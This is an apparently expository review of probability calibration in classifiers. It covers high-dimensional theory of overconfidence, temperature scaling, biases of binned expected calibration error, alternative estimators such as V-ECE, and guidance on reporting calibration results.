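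$$\text{Err}=\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{m}{\sqrt{q(1+\tau^2)}}.$$

For calibration at level $\ell$, take the cases on which the classifier outputs $\ell$. They all have the fitted score $s_\ell=\ln\frac{\ell}{1-\ell}$, and their true scores are normal with mean $(m/q)\,s_\ell$ and variance $1-m^2/q$. Averaging $\Phi(z/\tau)$ over these true scores gives the frequency of the positive class, and hence the gap:

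$$\Delta_\ell=\ell-\Phi\left(\frac{(m/q)\,s_\ell}{\sqrt{1-m^2/q+\tau^2}}\right).$$

Doubling all the fitted weights doubles $m$ and quadruples $q$. The test error depends on $m/\sqrt q$, so it stays the same, but the calibration changes because $m/q$ halves. Suppose $\tau=0.5$ and the true and fitted scores have a correlation of 0.955, which gives a test error of 17.4 percent. If predictions of 0.75 are calibrated with the original weights, only 63 percent of the cases with a prediction of 0.75 are positive after the weights are doubled.

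### Overconfidence without a penalty

According to Clarté and colleagues, *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and Xiong, 2021) showed that logistic regression without a penalty is systematically overconfident when the number of training cases is proportional to the number of dimensions. The labels came from a logistic rule, so the classifier had the right form and the overconfidence came from limited data alone. One cause is that the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the training sample, which makes the scores larger without adding information about new cases.

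The gap shrinks in proportion to $d/n$ as the data increase. Clarté and colleagues confirmed this numerically with 10 to 10,000 training cases per dimension. On logarithmic scales, the gaps at levels 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99 fell with slopes of −0.99, −1.00 and −1.04.

With little data the overconfidence becomes extreme. At $\tau=2$ and fewer than about 2.4 training cases per dimension, a flat boundary can separate the two training classes perfectly. Larger weights then always lower the training loss, so without a penalty they grow without limit. The ratio $m/q$ goes to zero and the gap becomes $\ell-\tfrac12$, so cases with a prediction of 0.75 are positive only half the time. But almost all predictions are close to 0 or 1, so the ECE approaches the test error, while the log-loss on new cases grows without limit.

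More data do not always remove the gap. Clarté and colleagues drew their labels from the normal curve $\Phi$, which differs slightly in shape from the logistic curve that the classifier fits. With unlimited data and $\tau=0.5$, the classifier is calibrated only at level 0.937. By their formula, it is overconfident by about 0.02 at level 0.75 and slightly underconfident at 0.99. They expect some mismatch of this kind in real data too.

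A classifier can be overconfident even when its test error is close to the lowest achievable. At $\tau=0.5$ with ten training cases per dimension, logistic regression without a penalty has a test error of 17.4 percent. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors in proportion to their probability given the data, has a test error of 17.3 percent, the lowest achievable with the same training data. Clarté and colleagues prove that the Bayes-optimal classifier is calibrated at every confidence level, whereas logistic regression is overconfident.

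### Tuning the penalty on error or on log-loss

A stronger penalty shrinks the weights and eventually turns overconfidence into underconfidence. Analysts usually try several strengths on validation data, and can choose the one with the lowest 0/1 error or the lowest log-loss. Clarté and colleagues found that choosing by log-loss gives a larger penalty. At $\tau=0.5$ the two resulting classifiers differ in test error by only about one case in 10,000.

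Their calibration differs more. With labels from a logistic rule, the loss-tuned classifier had the lower ECE. A third classifier used $\lambda=1$, the penalty that matches how the true weights were generated and so yields the most probable weight vector given the data. It had the highest ECE of the three. Correct assumptions about the weights therefore don't prevent overconfidence if the classifier uses only the most probable weights, without accounting for their uncertainty.

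Tuning on log-loss is not always better. With labels from the normal curve, the loss-tuned classifier was much less overconfident at level 0.75 in most settings, but more overconfident when there were more data and more noise. With very little data, it was mildly underconfident. Log-loss measures refinement as well as calibration, so the classifier that minimizes it need not be the best calibrated.

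### Double descent in calibration

In ordinary logistic regression, $d$ is both the number of inputs and the number of fitted weights, so a large gap could come from a hard problem or from a model with too many parameters. Clarté and colleagues separated these causes in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* by using a random features model, a two-layer neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights. They trained only the last layer, with penalised logistic regression, so adding features gives the classifier more parameters without changing the problem.

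Their main calculation has two training cases per input dimension and labels from a noisy logistic rule. The noise is heavy: someone who knew the rule would have a test error of about 0.332. Write $\rho(a,b)$ for the density of cases with true probability $a$ and predicted probability $b$. This joint distribution gives both measures:

$$\text{Err}=\iint_{b<1/2}a\,\rho(a,b)\,da\,db+\iint_{b>1/2}(1-a)\,\rho(a,b)\,da\,db,$$

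$$\Delta_\ell=\ell-\frac{\int a\,\rho(a,\ell)\,da}{\int\rho(a,\ell)\,da}.$$

The first integral counts positive cases that the classifier labels negative, and the second counts negative cases that it labels positive. The fraction in the formula for $\Delta_\ell$ is the average true probability among cases with prediction $\ell$. As before, a few equations determine the density in the limit of many dimensions. Simulations with 200 dimensions, averaged over 30 trials, agreed with the theory.

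With almost no penalty, the test error shows double descent. It peaks where the model has just enough features to separate its training data perfectly, and falls again as more are added. The gap at level 0.75 also peaks there, at 0.25, which means that a prediction of 0.75 contains no information about the class. Beyond the peak, more features improve calibration, so Bai, Mei and Xiong's result does not mean that more parameters always make overconfidence worse. The improvement depends on keeping a small penalty. Without any, the weights of a classifier that separates its training data would grow without limit, and the gap would stay at 0.25.

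Tuning the penalty removes the peak in test error but not, in this setting, the one in calibration:

| Classifier | Test error | Calibration at level 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no penalty | Peaks where the model first fits its training data | Overconfident, with a gap of up to 0.25 |
| Penalty tuned on error | Lowest of the trained classifiers | Overconfident throughout, with a peak |
| Penalty tuned on log-loss | Slightly higher | Changes from over- to underconfident as features are added |
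| Empirical Bayes | Almost the same as when tuned on log-loss | Very close to zero, with no peak |
| Tuned on error, then temperature scaling | Same as when tuned on error | Gap of about 0.001, with no peak |

Empirical Bayes chooses the penalty without validation data, by maximising the "evidence", the probability of the training labels averaged over the weights that the model's assumptions allow. It then averages the predictions over the weights that remain plausible after training. This takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, and averaging alone does not prevent overconfidence. When Clarté and colleagues gave the averaging classifier the error-tuned penalty, its test error was within about 0.00001 of the ordinary classifier's, and it too was overconfident.

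Clarté and colleagues found no peak in the tuned classifiers' calibration when they used ten training cases per dimension and less label noise. In this setting, tuning on error and tuning on log-loss also gave much more similar test errors. The loss-tuned and empirical Bayes classifiers were still the best calibrated before any recalibration.

### Conditional variance and temperature scaling

Clarté and colleagues also computed a conditional variance, which measures how much the Bayes-optimal prediction varies among cases that a classifier gives the same probability. It resembles grouping loss, but it leaves out differences that no classifier could have learned from the training data, because the Bayes-optimal prediction uses only those data.

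In the main setting, better calibration tended to come with a higher conditional variance. The loss-tuned classifier had a smaller calibration gap than the error-tuned one, but its predictions distinguished individual cases less well. Among cases with the same prediction, the Bayes-optimal score has variance $q_{\text{bo}}-m^2/q$, where $q_{\text{bo}}$ is its overall variance. The penalty with the largest $m^2/q$ also gives the lowest test error, so tuning on error minimizes this variance. Tuning on log-loss gives weights that are slightly less aligned with the true rule but have a better size.

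Temperature scaling removes the need for this compromise. Dividing the scores by $T$ changes $m$ to $m/T$ and $q$ to $q/T^2$, which changes the size of the weights but not $m^2/q$. After scaling, both tuned classifiers had a gap of around 0.1 percent at level 0.75. The classifier tuned on error kept its lower test error and also had the lower conditional variance, so Clarté and colleagues recommend tuning on error and then scaling. The variance still rose near the point where the model first fits its training data, because a temperature can't correct the direction of the weights.

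The gap of 0.1 percent is a best case, because the calculation uses the temperature that minimises the exact expected log-loss, as if the analyst had unlimited held-out data. The small gap is still a good reason to use some held-out data. Clarté and colleagues also tested the Laplace approximation, which needs no held-out data. It treats the uncertainty about the weights as a normal distribution around the fitted weights, and always makes this classifier less confident. That helps when the classifier is overconfident, but it worsened the loss-tuned classifier, which was already well calibrated.

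### When a single temperature is enough

In one solvable model, temperature scaling removes the calibration error completely. Berta and colleagues describe it in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. The two classes are equally common, and their inputs are normal with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives each case the score $s=w\cdot x$. Its mean is $M=w\cdot\mu$ among positive cases and $-M$ among negative ones, and its variance is $V=w^\top\Sigma w$ in both classes. The true log odds of the positive class, given the score, are therefore

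$$\frac{(s+M)^2-(s-M)^2}{2V}=\frac{2M}{V}\,s.$$

The classifier's own log odds are $s$, so dividing them by $T=V/(2M)$ calibrates the classifier at every level if $M$ is positive. The test error is $\Phi(-M/\sqrt V)$, which does not depend on the size of the weights.

For example, if $M=4$ and $V=16$, the test error is 15.9 percent and the right temperature is 2. A prediction of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 halves the log odds, which takes the square root of the odds and gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. The original classifier is therefore overconfident by 0.15 when it predicts 0.9.

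Refinement error, like test error, depends only on $M/\sqrt V$ and falls as this ratio rises. Berta and colleagues worked out that, in penalised logistic regression with many dimensions, the same penalty therefore minimises both, but a different penalty usually minimises calibration error. In one example, the best possible test error was 10 percent and there were two training cases per dimension. The penalty with the lowest log-loss lay between the one that minimised refinement error and the one that minimised calibration error. Choosing the penalty by refinement error and then applying temperature scaling lowered the log-loss by 2 percent in this example and by up to 25 percent in other settings.

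The inputs determine whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first as the penalty is relaxed. When most inputs are about equally informative, calibration error reaches its minimum first, a pattern that Berta and colleagues also see in image networks. This fits the finding from the logistic regression model, where all inputs are equally informative, that log-loss is lowest at a larger penalty than error is. When a few informative inputs are mixed with many poor ones, refinement error does so first, and tuning on log-loss should then give a smaller penalty than tuning on error.

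### Trained classifiers on synthetic data

All of these calculations assume Gaussian data, and none of the classifiers learns its own features. The Gaussian assumption may be the smaller problem, because mathematicians have proved that some non-Gaussian features, including random ones, give the same results as Gaussian features in high dimensions. Clarté and colleagues note a conjecture that this extends to features from trained networks. The lack of feature learning is more serious, because much of a deep network's performance comes from the features it learns. The calculations prove that limited data can cause overconfidence, but they can't predict how much overconfidence it will cause in a deep network.

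Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes (2025) relaxed both assumptions in *Calibrated and uncertain?* by training classifiers on synthetic data with two inputs and two equally common classes. Points lie in random directions from the centre, and their distances follow a different gamma distribution (a skewed curve) in each class. In one of the two main data sets, the true log odds of class 1 at distance $r$ are $\ln8-r/4$, so the probability of class 1 falls from 0.89 at the centre to 0.05 at a distance of 20. Four of the six methods used neural networks, including an ensemble and a network that randomly switches off some of its units. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, statistical models that become more flexible with more data.

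With 250 to 10,000 training points, all six methods were reasonably well calibrated where data were dense, and they improved with more data. In the sparse outer region, they were often miscalibrated unless the true probability happened to match the method's extrapolation. In the data set with the formula above, the networks followed the true probability almost perfectly even in the outer region. In the other data set, they first underestimated the probability of class 1 there and then overestimated it. The Gaussian process and the mixture model gave probabilities too close to one half in the outer region of both data sets.

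These errors have little effect on overall scores. The formulas for the two data sets place about 6 percent of cases in the outer region, so a gap of 0.1 throughout it adds only 0.006 to the ECE. Grefsrud and colleagues argue that a pull towards one half is desirable where training data are scarce, although it worsens the calibration score. They also measured each method's uncertainty about its own probabilities. For the networks with the standard ReLU activation, this uncertainty did not increase for points far outside the training data.

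The measures sometimes ranked the six methods differently, and a lower log-loss did not always come with better values on the others. Some disagreement is expected even when the true probabilities are known. Expected log-loss and the average KL divergence from the true probabilities differ only by the irreducible loss, which is the same for every method, so only sampling noise in the test set can make their rankings differ. ECE leaves out grouping loss, so its ranking can differ from theirs however large the test set is. Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising from their few small data sets.

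## How well test data reveal the true calibration error

With real data, analysts must judge a classifier without knowing the true probabilities of the test cases. This matters little for test error and log-loss, which are plain averages over the test cases. Such averages have no systematic error, and the spread of the individual values shows how far off they may be. For classifier A from the worked example, tested on 1,000 new random cases, the standard error would be 0.013 for the test error of 0.20 and 0.018 for the log-loss of 0.468.

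ECE depends on the calibrated score $C$, which analysts have to estimate by pooling cases with the same or similar predictions. A's binned ECE would average 0.014 on the same 1,000 new cases, although A's true ECE is zero and each of its two confidence levels could have its own bin.

### Sampling noise looks like miscalibration

In a perfectly calibrated group of 100 cases with confidence 0.8, the classifier gets 80 right on average, but its hit rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}=0.04$. ECE uses absolute values, so hit rates of 0.76 and 0.84 both count as a gap of 0.04. The average absolute deviation of normally distributed noise is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times its standard deviation, so the expected gap is about 0.032.

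The same calculation works for a whole test set. If a calibrated classifier has $n$ cases in $M$ equally full bins, with an accuracy of about $a$ in each, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\widehat{\text{ECE}}\big]\approx0.80\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)\,M}{n}}.$$

With fifteen bins and an accuracy of 0.8, the bias in the estimated calibration error is 0.039 for 1,000 test cases and 0.012 for 10,000. Halving the bias takes four times as many cases.

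The bias is largest for well-calibrated classifiers. If the true gap in the group of 100 were 0.02, the expected measured gap would be 0.036, hardly more than the 0.032 of a calibrated group. If the true gap were 0.10, the expected measured gap would also be 0.10, because noise would rarely reverse the gap's sign. Binned ECE is therefore more useful for identifying poorly calibrated classifiers than for comparing well-calibrated ones.

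### Errors cancel within a bin

Binning can also make the estimate too low. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.82 on half of the cases and is right on 92 percent of them, and has confidence 0.88 on the other half and is right on 78 percent. With ten equal-width bins, all the cases fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. Mean confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 0.85, so the binned ECE is zero. With fifteen bins, a boundary at 0.867 separates the two halves, and the binned ECE is 0.10, which is the true value.

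More data would not correct the zero. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues prove in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) that with a fixed set of bins, the estimate converges to a value no higher than the true error. For two classes and absolute gaps, it reaches the true error only if all the gaps within each bin have the same sign. Binned ECE is therefore inconsistent, meaning that it can stay wrong however large the test set is. It converges to the true value if the bins shrink as the test set grows and the true frequency changes smoothly with the prediction, but test data cannot confirm this smoothness.

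Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) show in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that the binned error can be zero when the true error is at least 0.49. For any choice of bins and any classifier whose outputs vary continuously over the whole scale, they construct outcomes that produce this gap. The classifier's outputs are too high in half of each bin and too low in the other half, so the errors cancel.

In a simulation by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, binning made some estimates of the ECE too high and others too low. The inputs came from two equally common normal distributions with means −1 and 1. One logistic model gave the true probabilities, another always gave one half, and a third had a slope with the wrong sign and a true ECE of about 0.56. In 1,000 repetitions with 10 or 100 bins, the estimates were almost always too high for the first two models, which were calibrated. For the third model,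 they were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and underestimates seemed to become more common as the number of cases per bin grew.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether binning hides calibration error in VGG16, an ImageNet classifier that was right on 64.3 percent of images. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, used 5,000 others to set bins with equal numbers of cases, and measured the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy on the remaining 25,000. With fifteen bins the measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. The absolute gaps used in ECE gave similar results.

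Noise also raises an uncorrected estimate as the number of bins grows, so the size of the increase matters. Noise adds about $a(1-a)M/n$ to the mean squared gap. With 25,000 cases and an average $a(1-a)$ of 0.15, noise alone would raise the root mean square gap from 0.02 to 0.04 only after about 200 bins were added.

### How many bins, and which kind

More bins reduce cancellation but increase noise. If the true frequency changes smoothly with the prediction, cancellation lowers the estimate by at most an amount proportional to $1/M$, while noise raises it in proportion to $\sqrt{M/n}$. Balancing the two gives a number of bins proportional to $n^{1/3}$, or roughly 20 for 10,000 cases if the unknown constants are close to 1. In *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021) instead propose $\sqrt{n}$ bins, which for 10,000 cases means 100 bins of about 100 cases each.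 A calibrated classifier with accuracy near 0.8 would then again have an expected binned ECE of 0.032.

Bins can have equal width or contain equal numbers of cases (equal mass). Modern networks give most cases a confidence close to 1, so with equal widths the top bin holds most of the data and a few others hold only a handful of cases each. Equal-mass bins are narrower where predictions are more common, but errors can still cancel in the wide bins.

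Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, compared these choices on simulated outputs with a known calibration error. They began with the outputs of ten image networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. For each network, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidence and another to its accuracy at each confidence. They calculated the true error from the two curves, drew 1,000 artificial test sets from them, and compared the average estimate with the true error. Like Kumar and colleagues, they measured calibration error as the root mean square gap.

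Equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three data sets. The advantage was smallest on ImageNet, where confidence was less concentrated near 1. The best number of bins grew with the number of cases, but it also depended on the classifier's confidence and accuracy curves, which an analyst doesn't know in advance. Roelofs and colleagues therefore proposed the monotonic sweep, which chooses the number from the data. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then computes the error with the last number of bins that had no such fall.

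A classifier trained on log-loss should be right more often when it is more confident, so a fall in accuracy between neighbouring bins is probably noise. The sweep relies on this assumption, and it had the lowest bias overall in the simulations. However, Roelofs and colleagues fitted only rising accuracy curves, so the assumption was true by construction. If a classifier's accuracy really does fall at some confidence levels, the sweep will stop too early and miss some of the error.

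### Subtracting the noise

For squared gaps, the noise can be estimated and removed. In a bin with $n_m$ cases, mean confidence $c_m$ and true hit rate $C_m$, the observed hit rate $a_m$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[(c_m-a_m)^2\big]=(c_m-C_m)^2+\frac{C_m(1-C_m)}{n_m}.$$

The last term is the noise, and $a_m(1-a_m)/(n_m-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of it. The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts this amount in every bin:

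$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\left[(c_m-a_m)^2-\frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m-1}\right].$$

If the classifier is right on 84 of the 100 cases at confidence 0.8, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0014, which leaves 0.0002. If it is right on exactly 80, the result is −0.0016. Although a squared error cannot be negative, its estimate must sometimes be negative so that the estimates for a calibrated classifier average out to zero.

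Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a classifier with $M$ possible outputs, the uncorrected estimator needs roughly in proportion to $M$ cases to estimate the squared calibration error to within half its true value, while the debiased estimator needs roughly in proportion to $\sqrt M$. They also tested both estimators on a CIFAR-10 network, recalibrated and limited to 10 or 100 possible outputs per class. They drew small samples from 7,000 test images and compared the estimates from them with the error on all 7,000. The debiased estimates were much closer, especially with small samples and many outputs.

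The correction removes noise but not cancellation, so the proof and the experiment both use classifiers with a limited set of outputs. The correction also has no exact version for the absolute gaps in ECE, and Kumar and colleagues offer only a heuristic for those.

In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the sweep had 31 percent lower average absolute bias than the debiased estimator when both used equal-mass bins. But the debiased estimator had lower bias when the simulated classifiers were perfectly calibrated, so an analyst who has just recalibrated a classifier has some reason to prefer it.

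Better estimators still need many cases. Roelofs and colleagues also simulated a test for miscalibration with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Even with the sweep, the test needed more than 10,000 cases to detect an error of 0.02, and with fewer than 500 cases it reliably detected only errors above 0.10. The simulation assumed confidence spread evenly between 0 and 1. Accurate networks tend to have confidence close to 1, which produces less noise, so these figures are only a rough guide for them.

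### How the choice of metric changes the winner

Researchers often use ECE to pick the best recalibration method, and their choice can depend on how they compute it. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) compared two forms of histogram binning, one that pools all the classes and one that treats each class separately. Histogram binning recalibrates a classifier by replacing each confidence with the hit rate of its bin on held-out data. The team scored both forms with the ordinary ECE and with a class-conditional version, which computes the error for each class before averaging.

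| Recalibration | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10: class-conditional | ImageNet: ECE | ImageNet: class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.067 | 0.224 |
| Histogram binning, pooled | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.181 |
| Histogram binning, by class | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.083 | 0.156 |

On both data sets, the pooled method has the lower ordinary ECE, while the class-by-class method has the lower class-conditional ECE. On ImageNet, the class-by-class method even has a higher ordinary ECE than no recalibration. Pooled histogram binning corrects almost exactly the quantity that ordinary ECE measures, so its low score is weak evidence of good calibration within each class.

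Nixon and colleagues also checked whether different metrics gave similar rankings of ten networks with the same architecture. The metrics differed in whether they used equal-width or equal-mass bins, all the probabilities or only the highest, and absolute or squared gaps, among other choices. Depending on the property held fixed, the average rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.62 on CIFAR-10, but only between 0.11 and 0.35 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Networks with the same architecture may differ very little in calibration, so some of this disagreement is probably noise. When Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, rankings of recalibration methods were much more stable with equal-mass bins than with equal-width ones.

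A large difference between methods can persist when the metric changes. *h-calibration* (2025) compares a new recalibration method with 20 existing ones on 15 tasks. The new method had the best average on each of the ten metrics for the predicted class, but the runner-up depended on the metric.

Roelofs and colleagues tested how often an estimator leads to the right choice of recalibration method. For each of their ten networks, they used fitted curves to find the best of histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. The usual fifteen-bin estimate picked the same method as the curves for three networks, and the sweep did so for those three and four others. The sweep's advantage therefore rests on only four networks, and the fitted curves again assumed that accuracy rises with confidence.

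### V-ECE: estimating the error without bins

A binned ECE uses the same outcomes twice, to estimate the hit rate and to measure the distance from it. V-ECE, which Berta and colleagues introduced in 2026, separates the two tasks. For a two-class problem it works as follows:

1. Divide the test cases at random into five parts, called folds.
2. For each fold, fit a recalibration function $g$ on the other four, using only the classifier's predictions and the outcomes.
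3. For each case in the remaining fold, check whether $g$ moves the prediction $f$ up or down. If up, record the outcome minus the prediction, $y-f$. If down, record $f-y$. If $g$ leaves the prediction unchanged, record zero.
4. Average the recorded values over all the cases, and report zero if the average is negative.

Suppose $g$ correctly moves the prediction up for a group of cases with $f=0.82$, of which 92 percent are positive. Each positive case adds 0.18 and each negative case adds −0.82. The average is $0.92\times0.18-0.08\times0.82=0.10$, which is the gap between 0.92 and 0.82. The average is the same whether $g$ moves the prediction to 0.83 or 0.95. If $g$ wrongly moves it down, the average is −0.10.

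The expected contribution of each case is therefore $|f-C|$ if $g$ has the right direction and $-|f-C|$ if it has the wrong one. Hence, before negative averages become zero,

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \operatorname{sign}\big(g_i(f_i)-f_i\big)\,(y_i-f_i)\right]\le\text{ECE},$$

where $f_i$ is the prediction for case $i$ and $g_i$ is the function fitted without that case's fold. For a calibrated classifier, the direction that $g$ chooses is only noise. But this noise comes from other cases, so the recorded values average zero, while a binned ECE would be positive.

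The method extends the variational identity, by which calibration error is the loss that the best recalibration would remove. No single proper loss gives absolute gaps, because its arch would need a kink at every prediction. Berta and colleagues use a different proper loss for each prediction $f$, with the arch $-|z-f|$, which has its kink exactly at $f$. If the recalibrated probability is $z$ and the outcome is $y$, the loss is

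$$\ell_f(z,y)=\operatorname{sign}(z-f)\,(f-y).$$

The loss is zero if the prediction stays at $f$. Its lowest expected value is $-|f-C|$, reached at any $z$ on the same side of $f$ as $C$. V-ECE is the average reduction in this loss on cases not used to fit $g$. With more than two classes, the same construction compares all the probabilities, without dividing the space of possible predictions into bins. For a two-class classifier, separate averages for the cases where $g$ lowers the predicted class's probability and the cases where $g$ raises it show how much of the error is overconfidence and how much is underconfidence.

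The lower bound applies to the average over many test sets, so an individual estimate can be too high. Replacing negative averages with zero can also push the expected value slightly above the true ECE when the classifier is almost calibrated. No estimator can be unbiased in every case. Suppose a classifier always outputs one half, and the true frequency of the positive class is $\theta$, so its ECE is $|\theta-\tfrac12|$. Any sequence of $n$ outcomes with $j$ positives has probability $\theta^j(1-\theta)^{n-j}$, so the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in $\theta$. This polynomial can't equal the ECE for every $\theta$, because polynomials are smooth and $|\theta-\tfrac12|$ has a kink at $\theta=\tfrac12$.

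### How accurate V-ECE is

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers trained on tabular data, with test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases. So that the true calibration error would be known, they trained a separate model, TabICLv2, to predict the real outcomes from each classifier's probabilities. They treated its output as the true frequencies and drew new labels from them. By default, V-ECE fits $g$ by temperature scaling, then corrects it with boosted decision trees.

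The comparison included 17 two-class estimators, counting V-ECE and its variants. The default V-ECE was among the most accurate at estimating the ordinary ECE. A variant with a simpler recalibration function was slightly better, and the binned ECE with fifteen equal-mass bins was nearly as accurate as the default. The median V-ECE was too low, at 84 percent of the true value, while the median binned ECE was too high, at 121 percent with equal-mass bins and 133 percent with equal-width bins.

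For the mean squared gap, V-ECE typically recovered less than half of the true value, because $g$ then has to estimate the size of the correction as well as its direction. The paper's main text reports that V-ECE was significantly more accurate here than the debiased estimator, but a table in the appendix shows no significant difference. The debiased estimator is also far quicker to compute, so it is still a sensible choice for squared gaps with two classes.

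With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators and typically recovered about 70 percent of the true absolute error. Three of the others were variants of V-ECE, and the only independent one was a kernel estimator whose median estimate was more than twice the true value. The result is still useful because few alternatives measure the calibration of all the probabilities together.

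A less biased estimate doesn't always rank classifiers better. Berta and colleagues ranked the eight two-class models on each data set by their estimated ECE. SmoothECE and the equal-width binned ECE came closer to the true order than V-ECE did. If an estimator overstates the error of all eight models by similar amounts, their order stays the same. But V-ECE gave the best overall ranking in the multiclass problems.

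The benchmark has limits too. The true frequencies came from a fitted model, whose errors may have made them rougher and harder to estimate than real ones. Many of the two-class models were also well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012. The results may not carry over to images or text.

### Kernel estimators

Kernel estimators replace bins with weighted averages. To estimate the true frequency at a prediction of 0.8, for example, they average outcomes, giving more weight to cases with predictions closer to 0.8. This avoids sharp boundaries, but the analyst has to choose a bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. A narrow bandwidth has the same problem as many small bins, and a wide one lets errors cancel.

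Posocco and Bonnefoy estimate the distribution of the predictions for all cases and for the positive cases alone, then combine the two with Bayes' rule to obtain the frequency of positive cases at each prediction. This gives a continuous reliability curve, and repeating the procedure on resampled test sets gives an uncertainty band around it.

In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, a kernel estimator that Zhang and others proposed in 2020 had the lowest bias for perfectly calibrated classifiers, but by far the highest for realistic ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that its settings suited the artificial example its inventors tested it on, but not the skewed confidence scores of real networks.

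### Testing whether a classifier is calibrated

An analyst can calculate how large the estimate would be if the classifier were calibrated, instead of trying to remove the noise. Vaicenavicius and colleagues do this with consistency resampling, a method from meteorology. They draw predictions from the test set with replacement, draw a new outcome for each from the predicted probabilities, and compute the binned error. Since the new outcomes follow the predicted probabilities, any error is noise. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of errors expected from a calibrated classifier. The p-value is the share of repetitions with an error at least as large as the observed one.

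For three networks on CIFAR-10, the table shows each observed error next to the average error for a calibrated classifier with the same predictions. The error for all ten probabilities is half the sum of the absolute gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Adaptive binning splits a bin only if it contains enough predictions.

| Network | Accuracy | Confidence, equal-width bins: observed / if calibrated | All ten probabilities, equal-width bins: observed / if calibrated | All ten probabilities, adaptive bins: observed / if calibrated |
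|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 93.3% | 0.038 / 0.002 | 0.059 / 0.029 | 0.041 / 0.007 |
| ResNet | 93.4% | 0.043 / 0.002 | 0.059 / 0.022 | 0.042 / 0.007 |
| LeNet | 72.7% | 0.007 / 0.010 | 0.219 / 0.215 | 0.027 / 0.023 |

With equal-width bins for all ten probabilities, comparing only the observed calibration errors would put LeNet and DenseNet in the wrong order. LeNet's error is 0.219, almost four times DenseNet's, but nearly all of it is noise because LeNet's predictions are spread over many bins with few cases in each. DenseNet's error is twice what a calibrated classifier would show.

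A p-value doesn't measure the size of the calibration error. With enough cases, a test will reject a classifier whose error is trivial, and with few cases it can miss a serious error. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also tracked LeNet during training on MNIST and found that the versions with the lowest validation log-loss quite consistently failed the calibration test. This can happen because log-loss rewards refinement as well as calibration.

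In 2019, Widmann and others proposed a kernel-based measure that avoids bins by comparing the differences between outcomes and predictions across pairs of similar cases. In 2023, Lee and others worked out the smallest miscalibration that any test can reliably detect with a given number of cases, assuming the true frequency changes smoothly with the prediction.

### What a reported ECE should state

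An ECE of 0.03 could be due entirely to noise with 1,000 test cases but be clear evidence of miscalibration with 50,000, so a report needs to include the number of test cases. The ECE expected from a calibrated classifier with the same predictions is just as useful, and consistency resampling can estimate it without new data. Roelofs and colleagues found that with 200 cases, a binned estimate of 0.12 could correspond to a true error of 0.05 or 0.08, depending on how the confidence was distributed.

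The report should also give the number of bins and whether they have equal width or equal mass, or name the estimator if it uses no bins. Results for several numbers of bins also help, because an estimate that rises as the bins get finer, even after a correction for noise, is a sign of cancellation.

The version of calibration error matters as much as the binning. It may use the confidence, the positive class's probability or every class's probability, and it may use absolute or squared gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The name may not be enough to identify the version. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that Nixon and colleagues define "static calibration error" as an average of separate errors for each class, while a widely used implementation pools the classes before taking absolute values. So gaps of opposite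 sign in different classes can cancel in the code but not in the published definition.

A reported ECE needs an interval, which analysts usually obtain by resampling the test cases. The interval shows how much the estimate varies, but it doesn't remove the bias. If a classifier assigns confidence 0.8 to 100 cases and gets exactly 80 right, the observed gap is zero, but the gaps in resampled data average 0.032. A binned ECE can't be negative, so an interval entirely above zero is not evidence of miscalibration. To be evidence, the observed ECE has to exceed what a calibrated classifier would produce on the same number of cases.

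## Evidence from trained neural networks

In 2005, neural networks were among the best-calibrated classifiers tested. By 2017, much deeper networks made far fewer errors on images but were badly overconfident, and some later designs combined low error with good calibration. These findings come from measurements of test error, log-loss and binned ECE. Some researchers isolated the effect of one feature by changing it and retraining the network. Others compared finished networks that differ in many ways, which doesn't show what caused a difference in the results.

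### Well-calibrated networks in 2005

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared ten kinds of classifier on eight two-class problems, including letter recognition, medical data and particle physics. They trained every classifier on 4,000 cases and tested it on 4,366 to 35,222 others. The neural networks' reliability diagrams followed the diagonal closely. Recalibration seemed likely to help on only one of the eight problems, and on average it made the networks slightly worse.

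Among the other methods, boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and support vector machines avoided probabilities near 0 and 1 and were therefore underconfident. Naive Bayes, which assumes that the inputs are independent within each class, pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1 and was overconfident. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that a network with a single logistic output already contains the kind of S-shaped correction that the other methods needed after training.

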